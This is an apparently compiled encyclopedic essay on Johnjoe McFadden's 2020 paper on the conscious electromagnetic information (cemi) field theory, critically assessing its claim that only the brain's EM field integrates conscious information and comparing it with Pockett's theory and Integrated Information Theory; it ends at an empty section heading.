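# Johnjoe McFadden's 2020 paper on integrated information in the brain's electromagnetic field

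## The paper and the theory it restates

Johnjoe McFadden, Professor of Molecular Genetics at the University of Surrey, proposed the conscious electromagnetic information theory, or cemi field theory. According to the theory, conscious experience is the part of the brain's electromagnetic field that influences what neurons do. Most neuroscientists look for consciousness in the firing of neurons and the signals that pass between them at synapses. McFadden accepts that most of what the brain does happens this way, but he places experience in the field around the neurons.

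In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) restated the theory he had first proposed twenty years earlier and gave a new argument for it. The paper came out on 22 September 2020 in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, an Oxford University Press journal. His central claim is that the information in a conscious experience must be physically together at one moment, and that only the brain's electromagnetic field can hold it together in this way.

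### The binding problem

McFadden starts from the binding problem, the question of how information handled in separate parts of the brain forms one experience. In the usual example, different groups of neurons respond to an apple's colour, outline and texture, yet the person looking at it sees one apple. McFadden thinks the problem is much wider than vision, and he opens with two quotations to show it. The first is from *Romeo and Juliet*: "Love is a smoke made with the fume of sighs." The nouns name an emotion, a dark vapour, a bad smell and a sound people make, and a reader takes them in as a single thought. The second is a question from the AI researcher Gary Marcus about how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, a kind of problem that Marcus thought the AI of the time could not handle. Freeing the rope takes several steps in the right order, but McFadden argues that a person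 seems to grasp the problem and its solution all at once.

McFadden (2002) had put the difficulty more sharply in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*. He imagined two separate neural networks, one that recognises green things and one that recognises round things, which are then joined by a wire so that the pair can pick out things that are both. If experience belongs to networks of neurons, the enlarged network ought to experience greenness and roundness bound together. But only one binary digit has passed between the two halves, and it describes neither greenness nor roundness. Someone who thinks that experience belongs to the organisation of the whole network will probably not be persuaded, since on that view nothing more needs to travel down the wire. The example does show that McFadden wants a solution in which both pieces of information are present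 in one physical thing.

Some writers deny that there is anything to solve, arguing that the unity of a visual scene is partly an illusion. In *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, McFadden (2002) conceded much of this. He agreed that people attend to only five or six objects in a scene, but argued that each of those objects is already complex. His example was the "impossible triangle", a drawing of a solid figure whose corners could not fit together in three dimensions. Each line is possible on its own, so only someone who takes in the whole figure can find it puzzling.

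### Information and the brain's field

McFadden uses "information" in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, to mean a correlation between the states of a sender and a receiver, measured in bits. If a lamp is on half the time, a neuron that fires exactly when it is on carries one bit about it, while a neuron that fires at random carries none. Following the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, McFadden counts information in the brain as conscious if it correlates with what people report.

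McFadden acknowledges that this test is too broad. Ion movement, the opening of channels in cell membranes, blood flow and the electromagnetic field all correlate with what a person reports seeing. Correlation doesn't distinguish the field from the other three, so his case for it depends on the further requirement that the information be physically integrated.

Electric charges and their motion produce an electromagnetic (EM) field, which exerts forces on other charges. Neurons work by moving ions, which are charged atoms, across their membranes, so every active neuron contributes to the field in the surrounding tissue. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the electric part of this field as voltages on the scalp, usually tens of microvolts, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic part from outside the skull. Electrodes implanted in the brain record larger voltages, up to about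 a millivolt. A scalp electrode combines the activity of ten square centimetres of cortex or more, and nobody can determine a unique set of sources from an EEG trace, because many arrangements would produce the same trace.

### From the 2000 book to the 2020 paper

Before McFadden, Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet had both proposed that the mind is some kind of field, but neither thought the field was one known to physics. McFadden identified this field with the brain's EM field in his book *Quantum Evolution* (2000), where he used the name "cem". Susan Pockett, a neurobiologist at the University of Auckland, independently published a similar proposal the same year.

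The two papers of 2002 developed the idea into a theory and added the "i", for information, to its name. They defined consciousness as the component of the field that is "downloaded" to motor neurons and can therefore be communicated to the outside world. McFadden also counted indirect routes, such as a memory that a person reports later. In *The CEMI Field Theory: Closing the Loop*, McFadden (2013) reviewed newer experiments on whether the field affects neurons, and admitted that the evidence in 2002 had been mainly circumstantial. A companion paper, *The CEMI Field Theory: Gestalt Information and the Meaning of Meaning* (McFadden, 2013), placed the meaning of words and images in the field as well.

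Much of the 2020 paper repeats this earlier work. The first paper of 2002 already contains the account of synchronous firing, the influence of the field on ion channels, the explanations of learning and of the will, and the dualism of matter and energy, sometimes in nearly the same words. McFadden adds a distinction between integrating information in time, through a chain of causes, and integrating it in space. He also proposes that conscious thinking consists of "algorithms in space", computations that the field carries out everywhere at once, and he argues from quantum physics that particles of matter are too localised to bind information as overlapping waves can.

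In *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, on his website, McFadden calls the proposal about algorithms "entirely novel". That slightly overstates its novelty, because in 2002 he was already citing work on "field computation" and writing that information in the field is unified "with zero time" between its components. The 2020 paper is better read as a sharper argument for an old claim than as a new theory.

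### The loop

The theory centres on a feedback loop between neurons and the brain's electromagnetic field. Ions crossing a neuron's membrane disturb the field nearby. In 2002 McFadden estimated that the disturbance from one neuron firing exceeds the thermal noise in other cells' membranes up to about 75 micrometres away. In a flat slice of human cortex, roughly 200 neighbours lie within that distance.

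The fields from many neurons superpose, so the total field at each point is the sum of their contributions. When neurons fire at unrelated times, the peaks of some coincide with the troughs of others and mostly cancel. When they fire synchronously, the peaks reinforce one another. Ten thousand equal sources in step produce ten thousand times the amplitude of one source, but with random timing they typically produce only about a hundred times (the square root of their number). So, on McFadden's account, only the information in synchronised neurons shows up in the field. He thinks this is why experimenters so often find synchrony together with awareness.

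Describing neurons as broadcasting when they fire is a simplification. Local field potentials are the voltages that an electrode inside the brain measures in the space between neurons. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, attributes these voltages largely to synapses and thinks that the firing itself has little effect on their shape. In a 2013 footnote, McFadden allowed that this may be true of EEG and MEG, but he argued that the synaptic activity follows from firing elsewhere, so the two remain correlated.

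Next, the total field acts back on the neurons. Their membranes contain voltage-gated ion channels, proteins that open when the voltage across the membrane changes enough. A resting neuron needs a change of tens of millivolts to fire, far more than the brain's field can supply. But if a neuron is already within a millivolt or so of its threshold, the field might determine whether it fires. Membrane voltages vary over about 130 millivolts, so McFadden estimated, "very crudely", that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is receptive to the field.

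McFadden uses that small fraction to explain why so little of the field's information is conscious. He estimates that about a trillion bits pass through the brain's field every second, while conscious thought involves roughly 40. A theory that equated consciousness with the whole field would have to account for the rest. McFadden argues that most of it never influences a neuron, and so never affects anything a person could report.

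Finally, the field helps to start an action by making some neurons more or less likely to fire, and the person experiences this influence as willing the action. In McFadden's view, the will still has causes, because every fluctuation in the field comes from earlier neural activity. But he thinks the conscious field affects what happens next, and he quotes William James's suggestion that consciousness might "load the dice" in a delicately balanced brain.

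### What McFadden uses the loop to explain

McFadden uses natural selection to explain why a brain would have both conscious and unconscious processes. Some effects of the field on neurons would have been useful, such as spreading information quickly, and others would have been a nuisance, like feedback in a sound system. Evolution would therefore have made some circuits more sensitive to the field and insulated others. This is a reasonable account of how two kinds of circuit could arise, but it assumes that the field-sensitive kind is the conscious one.

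McFadden uses the same division to explain why people can whistle while riding a bicycle but cannot read while holding a conversation. On his account, unconscious tasks run in parallel along separate neural pathways, while conscious tasks all go through one field. He compares two simultaneous thoughts to the ripples from two stones thrown into a pond. But ripples pass through each other unchanged, and thousands of radio stations can share the EM field because they use different frequencies. McFadden himself cited an EEG study in which one frequency band carried information about the eyes in a picture of a face while another carried information about the mouth. If two tasks do interfere with each other, it must be at the neurons that respond to the combined field, and he would need to show why those neurons cannot separate the signals.

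McFadden also uses the field to explain learning. A beginner at the piano has to attend to every finger, and on his account the field supplies small pushes that help the right neurons fire at the right moment. Many synapses are "Hebbian", meaning that they strengthen when the neurons on either side fire together, so with repetition the network comes to produce the same firing without the pushes. The pianist can then play without thinking, and conscious attention tends to spoil the performance. In 2002 McFadden wrote that he knew of no data clearly demonstrating that the field plays this role in natural learning. The 2020 paper cites studies in which magnetic pulses applied through the skull affected memory and learning, but these pulses drive neurons directly, so a theory without a conscious field would predict the same result.

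McFadden also tries to explain why awareness begins abruptly. As an experimenter slowly strengthens a faint stimulus, people start noticing it quite suddenly, and activity spreads across the brain in what Dehaene calls a "global ignition". McFadden attributes this to positive feedback. When only a few neurons fire in step, their field is too weak to recruit others. Once enough do, the field recruits more neurons, which strengthen it further, and the synchrony spreads rapidly. Such a loop would produce a sudden onset, but so would a loop of neurons exciting one another through synapses, so the suddenness is not evidence for one over the other.

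An epileptic seizure looks like a counterexample, because it combines very widespread synchrony with a loss of consciousness. Since 2002, McFadden has answered that a field in which everything oscillates together is strong but carries almost no information about the world.

### Matter, energy and Pockett's alternative

McFadden calls his position "scientific dualism". It divides the world into matter and energy, both of them physical, rather than the matter and spirit of traditional dualism, and it puts consciousness on the side of energy. He illustrates this with Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², adding that he does not mean that the brain converts one into the other. Hales and Ericson point out in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* (2022) that EM fields also hold the brain's atoms and molecules together, so the line between matter and energy is hard to draw inside a brain.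 Moving consciousness from matter to energy also doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. For that, McFadden borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. Consciousness, he writes, is what the information in the field "feels like" from the inside. He assumes this rather than deriving it from the physics.

Pockett's theory shows why the last part of the loop matters. She too holds that conscious experiences are identical with certain patterns in the brain's EM field. In her 2000 book she suggested that these patterns could cause behaviour, but she dropped that suggestion in 2002. She argues that the fields weaken with the cube of distance and exist only within a few millimetres of the neurons that generate them, so they cannot reach the neurons that move the body. She concludes that consciousness does not directly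 cause voluntary action, and she thinks independent evidence supports this. In Libet's experiments, the brain activity leading up to a spontaneous movement began about 350 milliseconds before the moment people said they decided to move. Other experimenters found that people given misleading feedback about when they moved also misdated the decision.

Pockett accepts that EM fields can make neurons fire but denies that the conscious patterns directly produce behaviour. McFadden still calls her conscious field a "ghost in the machine". He answers the objection about distance by saying that the field only has to act locally, on neurons in the cortex, because synchronised networks can relay the signal. He explains Libet's result by saying that the early activity produces a field too weak to affect firing, and that awareness comes once the field has grown. That fits the timing, but he had no measurement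 of when the field becomes strong enough, so it shows only that the theory is compatible with the result. A reviewer at Conscious Entities (2005), a website on the philosophy of mind, thought McFadden's version had the advantage because it avoids epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness does nothing. But if the brain's natural fields turn out to be too weak to influence behaviour, McFadden's theory is false, while Pockett's could still be true.

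### Reception

The University of Surrey promoted the 2020 paper with a press release, *New theory of consciousness proposed by Surrey Scientist* (2020), in which McFadden said of how matter becomes aware, "I believe this mystery has now been solved". The theory was not new. Innovations Report's *Consciousness*, an item on a science news site, had publicised the second of the 2002 papers when it appeared. Recognition from other researchers has been slower. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, which he reproduces on his website, McFadden complains that most published reviews of consciousness research ignore the EM field theories. He is an interested party, and there are exceptions, such as Closer to Truth's *McFadden's Conscious Electromagnetic Information Theory*, an entry in an online catalogue of theories. The largest collection of work on the subject is probably one published by Frontiers,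 with McFadden as one of its seven editors. In the editorial, *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe these theories as "a promising and growing subset" of theories of consciousness, and say that the idea of EM fields as the primary seat of consciousness remains a hypothesis. At least six of the fourteen papers they summarise have one of the editors among their authors, so the collection is not a fully independent assessment.

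## Whether only a field can integrate information

In the new argument of the 2020 paper, McFadden tries to show that neither neurons nor computers can hold a conscious thought together, whatever their wiring, and that a field can. The argument has five steps:

1. Information is physical. As the physicist Rolf Landauer insisted, it exists only as the state of some physical thing.
2. Integrated information therefore needs a carrier that is itself physically integrated.
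3. Logic gates and neurons combine information only through chains of causes in time.
4. A field combines information from many sources in space, at a single moment.
5. Conscious information is integrated, so its carrier is a field, and in the brain that means the electromagnetic field.

McFadden adds that the carrier of integrated information must be able to change something physical while acting as a unit, so the theory also needs the feedback loop from the field to the neurons.

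### Integration in time

McFadden uses the term "temporal integration" for what gates and neurons do. He illustrates it with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the library and the colleges and then asks where the University is. McFadden points out that a university combines a great deal of information without gathering it in one place. An offer letter depends on application forms, exam results and the judgement of several academics, but these take effect one after another, and nothing in Oxford has to contain them all at once.

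McFadden finds the same pattern in an AND gate, a basic component of computers that outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output depends on both inputs at an earlier time. But a single output bit cannot record two input bits, and the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. McFadden concludes that no physical state corresponds to the integrated information. He then imagines a computer that searches photographs for the actress Jennifer Aniston. By the time the last gate triggers the words "this is Jennifer Aniston", the first gates may be working on the next photograph. McFadden (2023) made a similar point in *Carving Nature at Its Joints* about a computer that forecasts the weather. The gate that outputs "rain" receives only a few bits from its neighbours, however many measurements went into the forecast.

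McFadden argues that neurons cannot integrate information either. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a cell in the human brain that responds to pictures of the actress, has only a firing rate, which cannot represent her eyes, her hair and everything else a person sees. A large group of neurons could represent all of this between them, but he argues that the group would be no more unified than the colleges of Oxford. In his view, physical connections do not unify the neurons, because the other cells of the body are also connected and people are not aware of everything that happens in their bodies.

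Part of this argument depends on the photographs changing. If the same photograph stays in front of the camera, the gates settle, and the inputs, intermediate results and answer all exist at the same time. Much the same happens in someone who looks at a face for ten seconds. So timing alone can't distinguish circuits from fields. The pieces of information are still in different gates or neurons, but McFadden needs to explain why that should matter.

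### Whether the carrier has to be one thing

Landauer's principle doesn't show that only a field can integrate information. It rules out information with no physical basis, but a network of neurons is just as physical as a field. Ryle's story may even count against McFadden. The visitor looked for the University as one more building, when it is the way the buildings and people are organised. Ryle thought philosophers made the same mistake about the mind. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on organisation could say that McFadden makes the visitor's mistake when he asks where the integrated information is.

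The case for a single carrier therefore rests on intuition. Poom (2026) illustrates this intuition in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* by imagining the brain's neurons spread throughout the Earth's volume, about one to every ten cubic kilometres, and joined by optical fibres. By his estimate, messages would arrive no later than they do in a head, because light is so much faster than nerve signals. Every neuron would do what it did before, but none would have access to the state of the whole, and Poom thinks such a network cannot explain a unified experience.

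Many people will share his doubt, but neurons inside a skull have no access to the whole either. A functionalist, who thinks consciousness depends on what a system does, will say that the scattered brain is conscious too. A theory can reasonably assume that conscious information needs a single carrier, but McFadden is wrong to present this assumption as a consequence of physics.

### A logic gate made of fields

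If the carrier does have to be a single thing, McFadden's theory requires a field that combines many sources, reaches many receivers, and preserves what each source contributed. His everyday examples of integration by a field include a person's weight, in which the pull of the whole planet's mass combines into one force, and the direction of a compass needle, which depends on the planet's magnetism. He also mentions a thousand people watching the same programme on their phones in a thousand places, where one signal reaches many receivers.

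McFadden's main example is an AND gate that works through a field. Each of two sources either oscillates, which stands for 1, or stays still, which stands for 0. A receiver responds only when both oscillate. He says the receiver can be anywhere in the field, so the whole computation is spread through space.

He gives no numbers, so the ones used here are only an illustration of how the gate would work. Each source produces an oscillation of strength 1 at the receiver, the two oscillate in step, and the receiver responds to a total of 1.5 or more. The last column gives the totals if source B is farther away and contributes only 0.5.

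| Source A | Source B | Total at equal distances | Output | Total with B farther away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

When A and B are equally far from the receiver, the gate works as long as they oscillate in phase. If B oscillates in the opposite phase, its peaks meet A's troughs, the total is 0 and the receiver does nothing. McFadden therefore says that computation in a field requires synchronous firing, and he expects consciousness to correlate with synchrony rather than with firing rates.

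However, the field preserves its inputs no better than an ordinary gate does, because a total of 1 does not show which source was on. McFadden objected that an ordinary gate's one output cannot encode two inputs, and he objected to the Jennifer Aniston neuron, with its single firing rate, for the same reason. Both objections also apply to the total at a point in a field.

Unequal distances help a little. With B farther away, the four totals all differ, so a receiver that measured the total exactly could recover both inputs. But with *n* sources there are 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. If no source contributes more than 1, every total lies between 0 and *n*, so some pair of totals must lie within *n*/(2ⁿ − 1) of each other. For 20 sources that gap is at most about 0.00002, and for 200 it is about 10⁻⁵⁸. (A real electromagnetic field has six components at each point, three electric and three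 magnetic, but the precision required still grows exponentially.)

Noise prevents a single reading of the field from being that precise. McFadden estimates the thermal noise across a neuron's membrane at about 13 microvolts, and says local field potentials usually reach 1,000 microvolts at most. With those figures, a single reading could distinguish fewer than eighty levels, or roughly six bits. A receiver could get more information by measuring the field over time, as a radio does when it separates stations by frequency. But it would then be combining information over time, and McFadden proposed the field as a way to avoid that.

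It is also doubtful that the field does the computing. Fields in the brain add together, and addition alone cannot produce AND. If a weighted sum of A and B is 0 whenever only one source is on, both weights must be 0, so the sum is also 0 when both are on. The logic comes from the threshold of the receiver, which is made of matter. If moving the receiver reduces B's contribution from 0.5 to 0.4, the two sources together reach only 1.4 and the gate stops working. If the receiver is so close to A that A contributes 2, it responds whenever A is on, regardless of B. The result therefore depends on where the receiver is in the field, and McFadden is wrong to say that it could be anywhere.

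Some field theorists also doubt this part of the argument. Strupp (2024), in *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, argues that once waves have interfered, nobody can recover the originals without already knowing what they were. He regards interference as ordinary information processing done wirelessly, which may lose information. He instead locates integration in the forces that electric charges exert on one another. But those forces also add up, so an ion among many charges is subject to one total force. Strupp recognises that signals blur together at the scalp, and replies that electrodes on the cortex pick up finer patterns. Those patterns extend across many points, though, and the difficulty is how much information any one point can hold.

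### Waves and particles

McFadden's claim that a field integrates information at a single moment is a very good approximation. Changes in any field take time to travel, so the field at a point depends on what its sources did slightly earlier. Strictly speaking, then, integration by a field is a chain of causes too. But over 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, the delay in a vacuum is about 0.5 nanoseconds. Even if brain tissue slowed the signal a thousandfold, the delay would be half a microsecond, while one cycle of a 40-hertz brain rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds.

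Physicists call a field quasi-static when its sources change slowly compared with the time changes in the field take to cross the region being studied. In practice, the field at each moment then depends on the charges and currents at that moment. *A formalism for the long-distance magnetic field generated by populations of neurons* (2021) sets out this condition. A 40-hertz wave in a vacuum would be 7,500 kilometres long, compared with about 12 centimetres for a typical Wi-Fi wave. Poom, who supports field theories, accepts that the brain's currents oscillate far too slowly to radiate energy as an aerial does, and that the field they produce fades rapidly with distance. Contributions from different neurons do reinforce and cancel one another, as McFadden says, but they don't travel through the brain like radio broadcasts.

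McFadden also uses quantum physics to argue that matter cannot integrate information in the way he requires. Every particle of matter has a de Broglie wavelength, equal to Planck's constant divided by its momentum. For an electron with one electronvolt of kinetic energy, this is 1.23 nanometres, which is larger than an atom. A proton is about 1,800 times heavier, so at the same speed its wavelength is about 1,800 times shorter. In benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, some electrons spread around the whole ring while the protons stay in their nuclei. McFadden imagines writing a 0 or a 1 on each of three protons and three of these electrons. A reader would have to visit three atoms to read the protons, but he thinks it could read all three electrons at any atom in the ring.

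Bigger objects behave even less like waves. In 2019 experimenters detected wave behaviour in molecules of up to 2,000 atoms, whose wavelengths were about 100,000 times smaller than the molecules. Photons, the particles of the electromagnetic field, have no mass, and McFadden infers from this that their waves extend to infinity and overlap throughout the brain.

McFadden is right that electrons spread out more than protons, but it doesn't follow that each atom holds all their information. Benzene has six of these shared electrons, not three, and because electrons are indistinguishable, nobody could write a separate bit on each one and read it back. A measurement at one atom may find an electron there, but it does not reveal the state of all the other electrons. Having no mass doesn't make a wave long either, since X-ray photons have no mass and their wavelengths can be smaller than an atom.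 The extent of the brain's field depends on how the brain's charges and currents are arranged, not on the de Broglie wavelength.

### The photon's point of view

An anonymous reviewer of *Carving Nature at Its Joints* objected, in the review record published by *Entropy*, that the examples of weight and the compass both reduce the contributions of many particles to one or a few quantities. The reviewer contrasted this with conscious experience, which combines many elements into a whole while keeping them distinct. McFadden replied that the reduction happens only when the field acts on matter. He wrote that in the field's own frame of reference there is no time or space between a mountain in Australia and the chair beneath him, so all the information is present in the field where he sits.

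In the 2020 paper, McFadden again argues that photons, because they travel at the speed of light, experience neither space nor time between leaving one electron and reaching another. When he says that consciousness is what information feels like from the inside, he means "from the frame of the photons encoding that information". But photons have no such frame in special relativity, because an object is at rest in its own frame and light travels at the same speed in every frame. The time that passes for a traveller shrinks towards zero as the traveller approaches the speed of light, but no frame of reference reaches that limit.

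McFadden cites Einstein's thought experiment about light as a precedent for taking a photon's point of view. But Einstein imagined chasing a light beam, and his theory implies that nobody can catch one. If photons did have a point of view, photons from a desk lamp would have one too. McFadden's reply to the reviewer depends on the photon's frame of reference, so the reviewer's objection stands.

The same reviewer pointed out that most electromagnetic fields split into independent components, each with its own frequency, wavelength and polarisation (the direction in which it oscillates). McFadden answered that a mathematician can decompose a field without physically separating it. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the components still pass through one another unchanged, like the ripples in McFadden's pond. The reviewer also suggested that matter might hold inseparable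 information, as it does in quantum entanglement. McFadden agreed that this can happen in exotic states of matter, but said such states are infeasible in the brain. His claim that only fields can integrate information therefore applies to brains and ordinary matter, but not to every physical system.

### How far the information reaches

McFadden writes that trillions of bits are "instantaneously present at each point in the field". Yet in the same paper he repeats his estimate that one neuron's disturbance reaches at most about 200 others, now giving the distance as 80 micrometres. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The two statements are consistent only if "present" includes contributions far too small to have any effect. At eight centimetres, a thousand times farther away, a neuron's contribution would be a million times weaker under the inverse-square law that McFadden gives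 for the electric part of the field, and a billion times weaker under the inverse-cube law he gives for the magnetic part.

One of McFadden's examples shows that a field can hold information without spreading it. The artist Andrzej Lenard makes magnetic pictures, including a portrait of the actor Robert Downey Jr that appears in iron filings. McFadden thinks the portrait is closer to the physical reality of a thought than a firing neuron is, but he concedes that each part of the image stays in its own place. His theory requires a field that mixes its information, and mixing makes the separate contributions hard to recover.

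McFadden relies on synchronised networks to relay the signal across the brain. But their long-range links are nerve fibres and synapses, which pass the signal on step by step, so by his own definition they integrate it over time. If such relays can bind one side of a scene to the other, it's unclear why the brain needs a field to do it. If they can't, the field binds information only within small neighbourhoods.

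When neurons fire in synchrony, their field reaches farther, but the rhythm they share carries farthest, and the differences between them tend to average out. The *Entropy* reviewer similarly said that over centimetres the signals of individual neurons become "jumbled together into a mean field" with much less information than the neurons had. McFadden agreed that synapses are better for most of what the brain does, but said that the field has advantages of its own. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, still holds that the field at one neuron's membrane integrates its information with that of all the brain's synchronously firing neurons.

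In 2023 Jonathan Edwards of University College London challenged this claim while reviewing a paper on "planetary consciousness" that relied on cemi theory. He argued that a phone detects the field only at its aerial, and registers how the field changes over time rather than its shape in space. Similarly, a neuron could sample only the field around its dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. If every neuron did read the same global pattern, there would be millions of subjects, one for each cell. Edwards does not object to that possibility, but cemi theory is meant to explain why there is only one. He adds that nerve fibres branch and can send the same signal to millions of cells, so cells can share a pattern without a field.

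A defender of the theory could avoid positing millions of subjects by saying that the field itself is the subject and the neurons only respond to it. But the information would then be spread across the brain in a pattern, and no point in the field and no neuron would hold all of it. The same is true of a network of neurons. The field has the advantage of being continuous, but McFadden would need a further argument that continuity is what unifies an experience.

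If consciousness needs a field, McFadden has good reasons for choosing the electromagnetic one. The weak and strong nuclear forces act only within atomic nuclei. Gravity acts over long enough distances, but it doesn't reflect what neurons are doing and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't influence their firing. McFadden does not show that consciousness needs a field, though. Landauer's principle is sound, and fields do combine contributions from different places almost at once, but he assumes without showing that integrated information requires a single carrier. A field that adds its sources together also does not keep their information intact at every point.

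## Integrated Information Theory and the limits of a single mind

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced Integrated Information Theory (IIT) in 2004. Like McFadden, he starts from the observation that an experience is a single whole, and he holds that its physical basis must be a whole too. But Tononi looks for this unity in the way a system's parts affect one another, while McFadden looks for it in the brain's electromagnetic field. Both also have to explain why the unity stops where it does, so that each person has a single, separate mind.

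### What IIT requires of a conscious system

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version of the theory, starting from the properties they think every experience must have. Their example is someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person, and it is this particular experience. Its left and right sides form a single whole. It has definite limits, since it includes the wall in front but not the one behind. It also has structure, because the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room.

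Next they look for physical systems with matching properties. They define physical existence as cause-effect power, the ability to be affected and to have effects. A conscious system must, as a whole, have this power over itself. To test for this, they compare the intact system with the same system after a cut that stops some parts from influencing others. Integrated information measures what is lost through the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, the system does not count as a single thing.

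A pair of switches can illustrate the idea. Each switch copies the other's last position, and at the moment A is on and B is off. This state determines both the previous state and the next one, which are each A off and B on. If a cut replaces each incoming signal with a coin toss, the probability of that next state falls from 1 to 1/4, so the switches together determine their next state in a way they can't separately. If each switch copied itself instead, the next state would be just as predictable, but a cut between the switches would change nothing. One-way influence isn't enough either, because if B copies A but A ignores B, a cut that blocks only B's influence on A changes nothing.

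Many overlapping systems in a brain could pass this test, so IIT adds a rule called exclusion. Among systems that share parts, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. If a network scores 10 and the same network with one more neuron scores 9, the larger network has no experience of its own. Albantakis and colleagues use φ for the score that selects the system. They use Φ for the quantity of consciousness, which they take to be a total over all the causes, effects and overlaps inside that system. McFadden and his reviewers use Φ for both.

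IIT also identifies the character of an experience with the pattern of causes and effects. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) list the theory's explanation of visual space among its achievements. In a grid of units connected to their neighbours, dividing a continuous patch always severs a connection. These patches overlap in the same way as the regions a person can pick out in a visual scene, and Tononi's group argues that this is why space feels extended.

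### McFadden's remarks in 2020

McFadden's 2020 paper discusses IIT only in scattered remarks. In one, McFadden complains that IIT and other theories use "arbitrary or ill-defined thresholds" for consciousness, while his own relies on a measurable quantity, the field strength needed to influence neurons. This misdescribes IIT, which has no threshold. Under its exclusion rule, the system with the highest score among overlapping systems is the conscious one, however low that score is.

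McFadden also says that conscious thoughts need not be the most integrated ones. Running over rough ground takes a lot of coordination and can happen without awareness, while a stubbed toe immediately takes over a person's thoughts. But IIT ranks systems rather than tasks, and a simple pain can occur in a highly integrated network while a difficult movement depends on circuits outside it. McFadden is closer to IIT on qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Like its supporters, he regards qualia as what integrated information feels like, though he thinks the information has to be in a field.

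In 2023 McFadden extended his criticism about integration in time to IIT, writing that the last gate in his weather-forecasting computer integrates the whole forecast "in the IIT sense". This is a mistake because IIT measures the integration of a whole system, not of its last component, and a strictly one-way chain of gates would score zero.

IIT's calculation uses the system's present state and current causal mechanisms, as Barrett and colleagues explain, so it doesn't add up information over a history either. It involves the past and future because the present state makes some earlier and later states more probable than others. In the pair of switches, both positions and both connections exist at the same moment, so it doesn't matter that an input might change before an output appears. McFadden can still object that the switches are in different places and that no single thing contains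 both positions. His disagreement with IIT is therefore about whether a pattern of causes can unify an experience, which the charge about time doesn't settle.

### Integrated information in a field

Adam Barrett, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, tried to combine the two approaches. In *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (2014), he proposed that consciousness comes from integrated information in the configuration of a fundamental field. He argued that if consciousness is a basic property of the world, the amount of it cannot depend on how an observer describes a system. Tononi had assigned a photodiode one bit because it is either on or off, but the electrons in its wire fluctuate among many states, and describing the field around them would give a different number. Barrett therefore wanted a formula for continuous fields, which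 physicists regard as more fundamental than switches or neurons.

McFadden cites this proposal as similar to his own, but the two differ considerably. McFadden assumes that a field is integrated because it is a field, whereas Barrett wants to measure how integrated each patch of the field is. Barrett expects tiny amounts of consciousness almost everywhere, and he doesn't require the field to steer the brain. He describes neurons as the "scaffolding" that sustains a complex field, and thinks neuroscientists should keep explaining the contents of experience through neural activity.

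Barrett had two criticisms of earlier field theorists, including McFadden. He said they believed that if a surgeon cut a slab of cortex's outgoing nerve connections, the slab could still contribute to what the person reports, because its field would still reach the rest of the brain. Barrett replied that the cut would change the field, because the field doesn't exist independently of the neurons. That shows the experience would change, but not that the slab's field would have no effect on its neighbours. His second criticism was that no earlier theory connected the physics of the field to any feature of experience. This is unfair to McFadden, who proposed in his 2000 book that the field integrates the brain's information, and who used this to explain why experience is unified. The criticism is fairer if it is about detail, because McFadden has nothing comparable to IIT's account of visual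 space. When a reviewer raised this in 2023, he agreed that he had not addressed such features in his papers.

Barrett's version has its own serious gap, the lack of a formula. IIT's existing formula is not much help, as Barrett and Mediano (2019) showed for version 3.0 of the theory in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*. The calculation needs a measure of the distance between states, but IIT gave no principled way to choose one for parts with more than two states. The calculation also treats all possible states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity without exact limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

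The third problem is memory, because IIT's formula assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a walker tosses a coin before each step to choose left or right, and an observer records only whether the walker is to the right of a line. The present record doesn't determine the probability that the walker will still be there after the next step, because that depends on how far past the line the walker is. Brain activity has this kind of memory at many levels, from EEG to ion channels. IIT requires researchers to use whichever level of description gives the highest Φ, so Φ is undefined if even one level has this problem.

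Albantakis and colleagues have since adopted a new measure of difference, which they say is the only one consistent with their postulates. Barrett and colleagues find that the problems with continuous quantities and memory remain, and that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The best-known evidence for IIT comes from experiments in which researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure the diversity of the EEG response. The response is less diverse in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, as IIT predicts. But this measure of diversity has no mathematical link to the Φ of a brain, and other theories can explain the result too. Field theorists can't count this result as support for their theories merely because EEG records a field. Sanfey (2023) points out in *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* that the evidence they cite does not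 show that the field is conscious rather than the system producing it.

Barrett and Mediano suggest that a formula based only on a system's state at one instant might avoid the problems with continuous quantities and memory. Such a formula would bring IIT closer to McFadden's demand for integration at a single moment, but would give causes and effects a smaller role in the theory. In 2026 Barrett and colleagues were still calling for a field version of the theory, and were agnostic about whether anyone could build one.

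### The 2023 dispute

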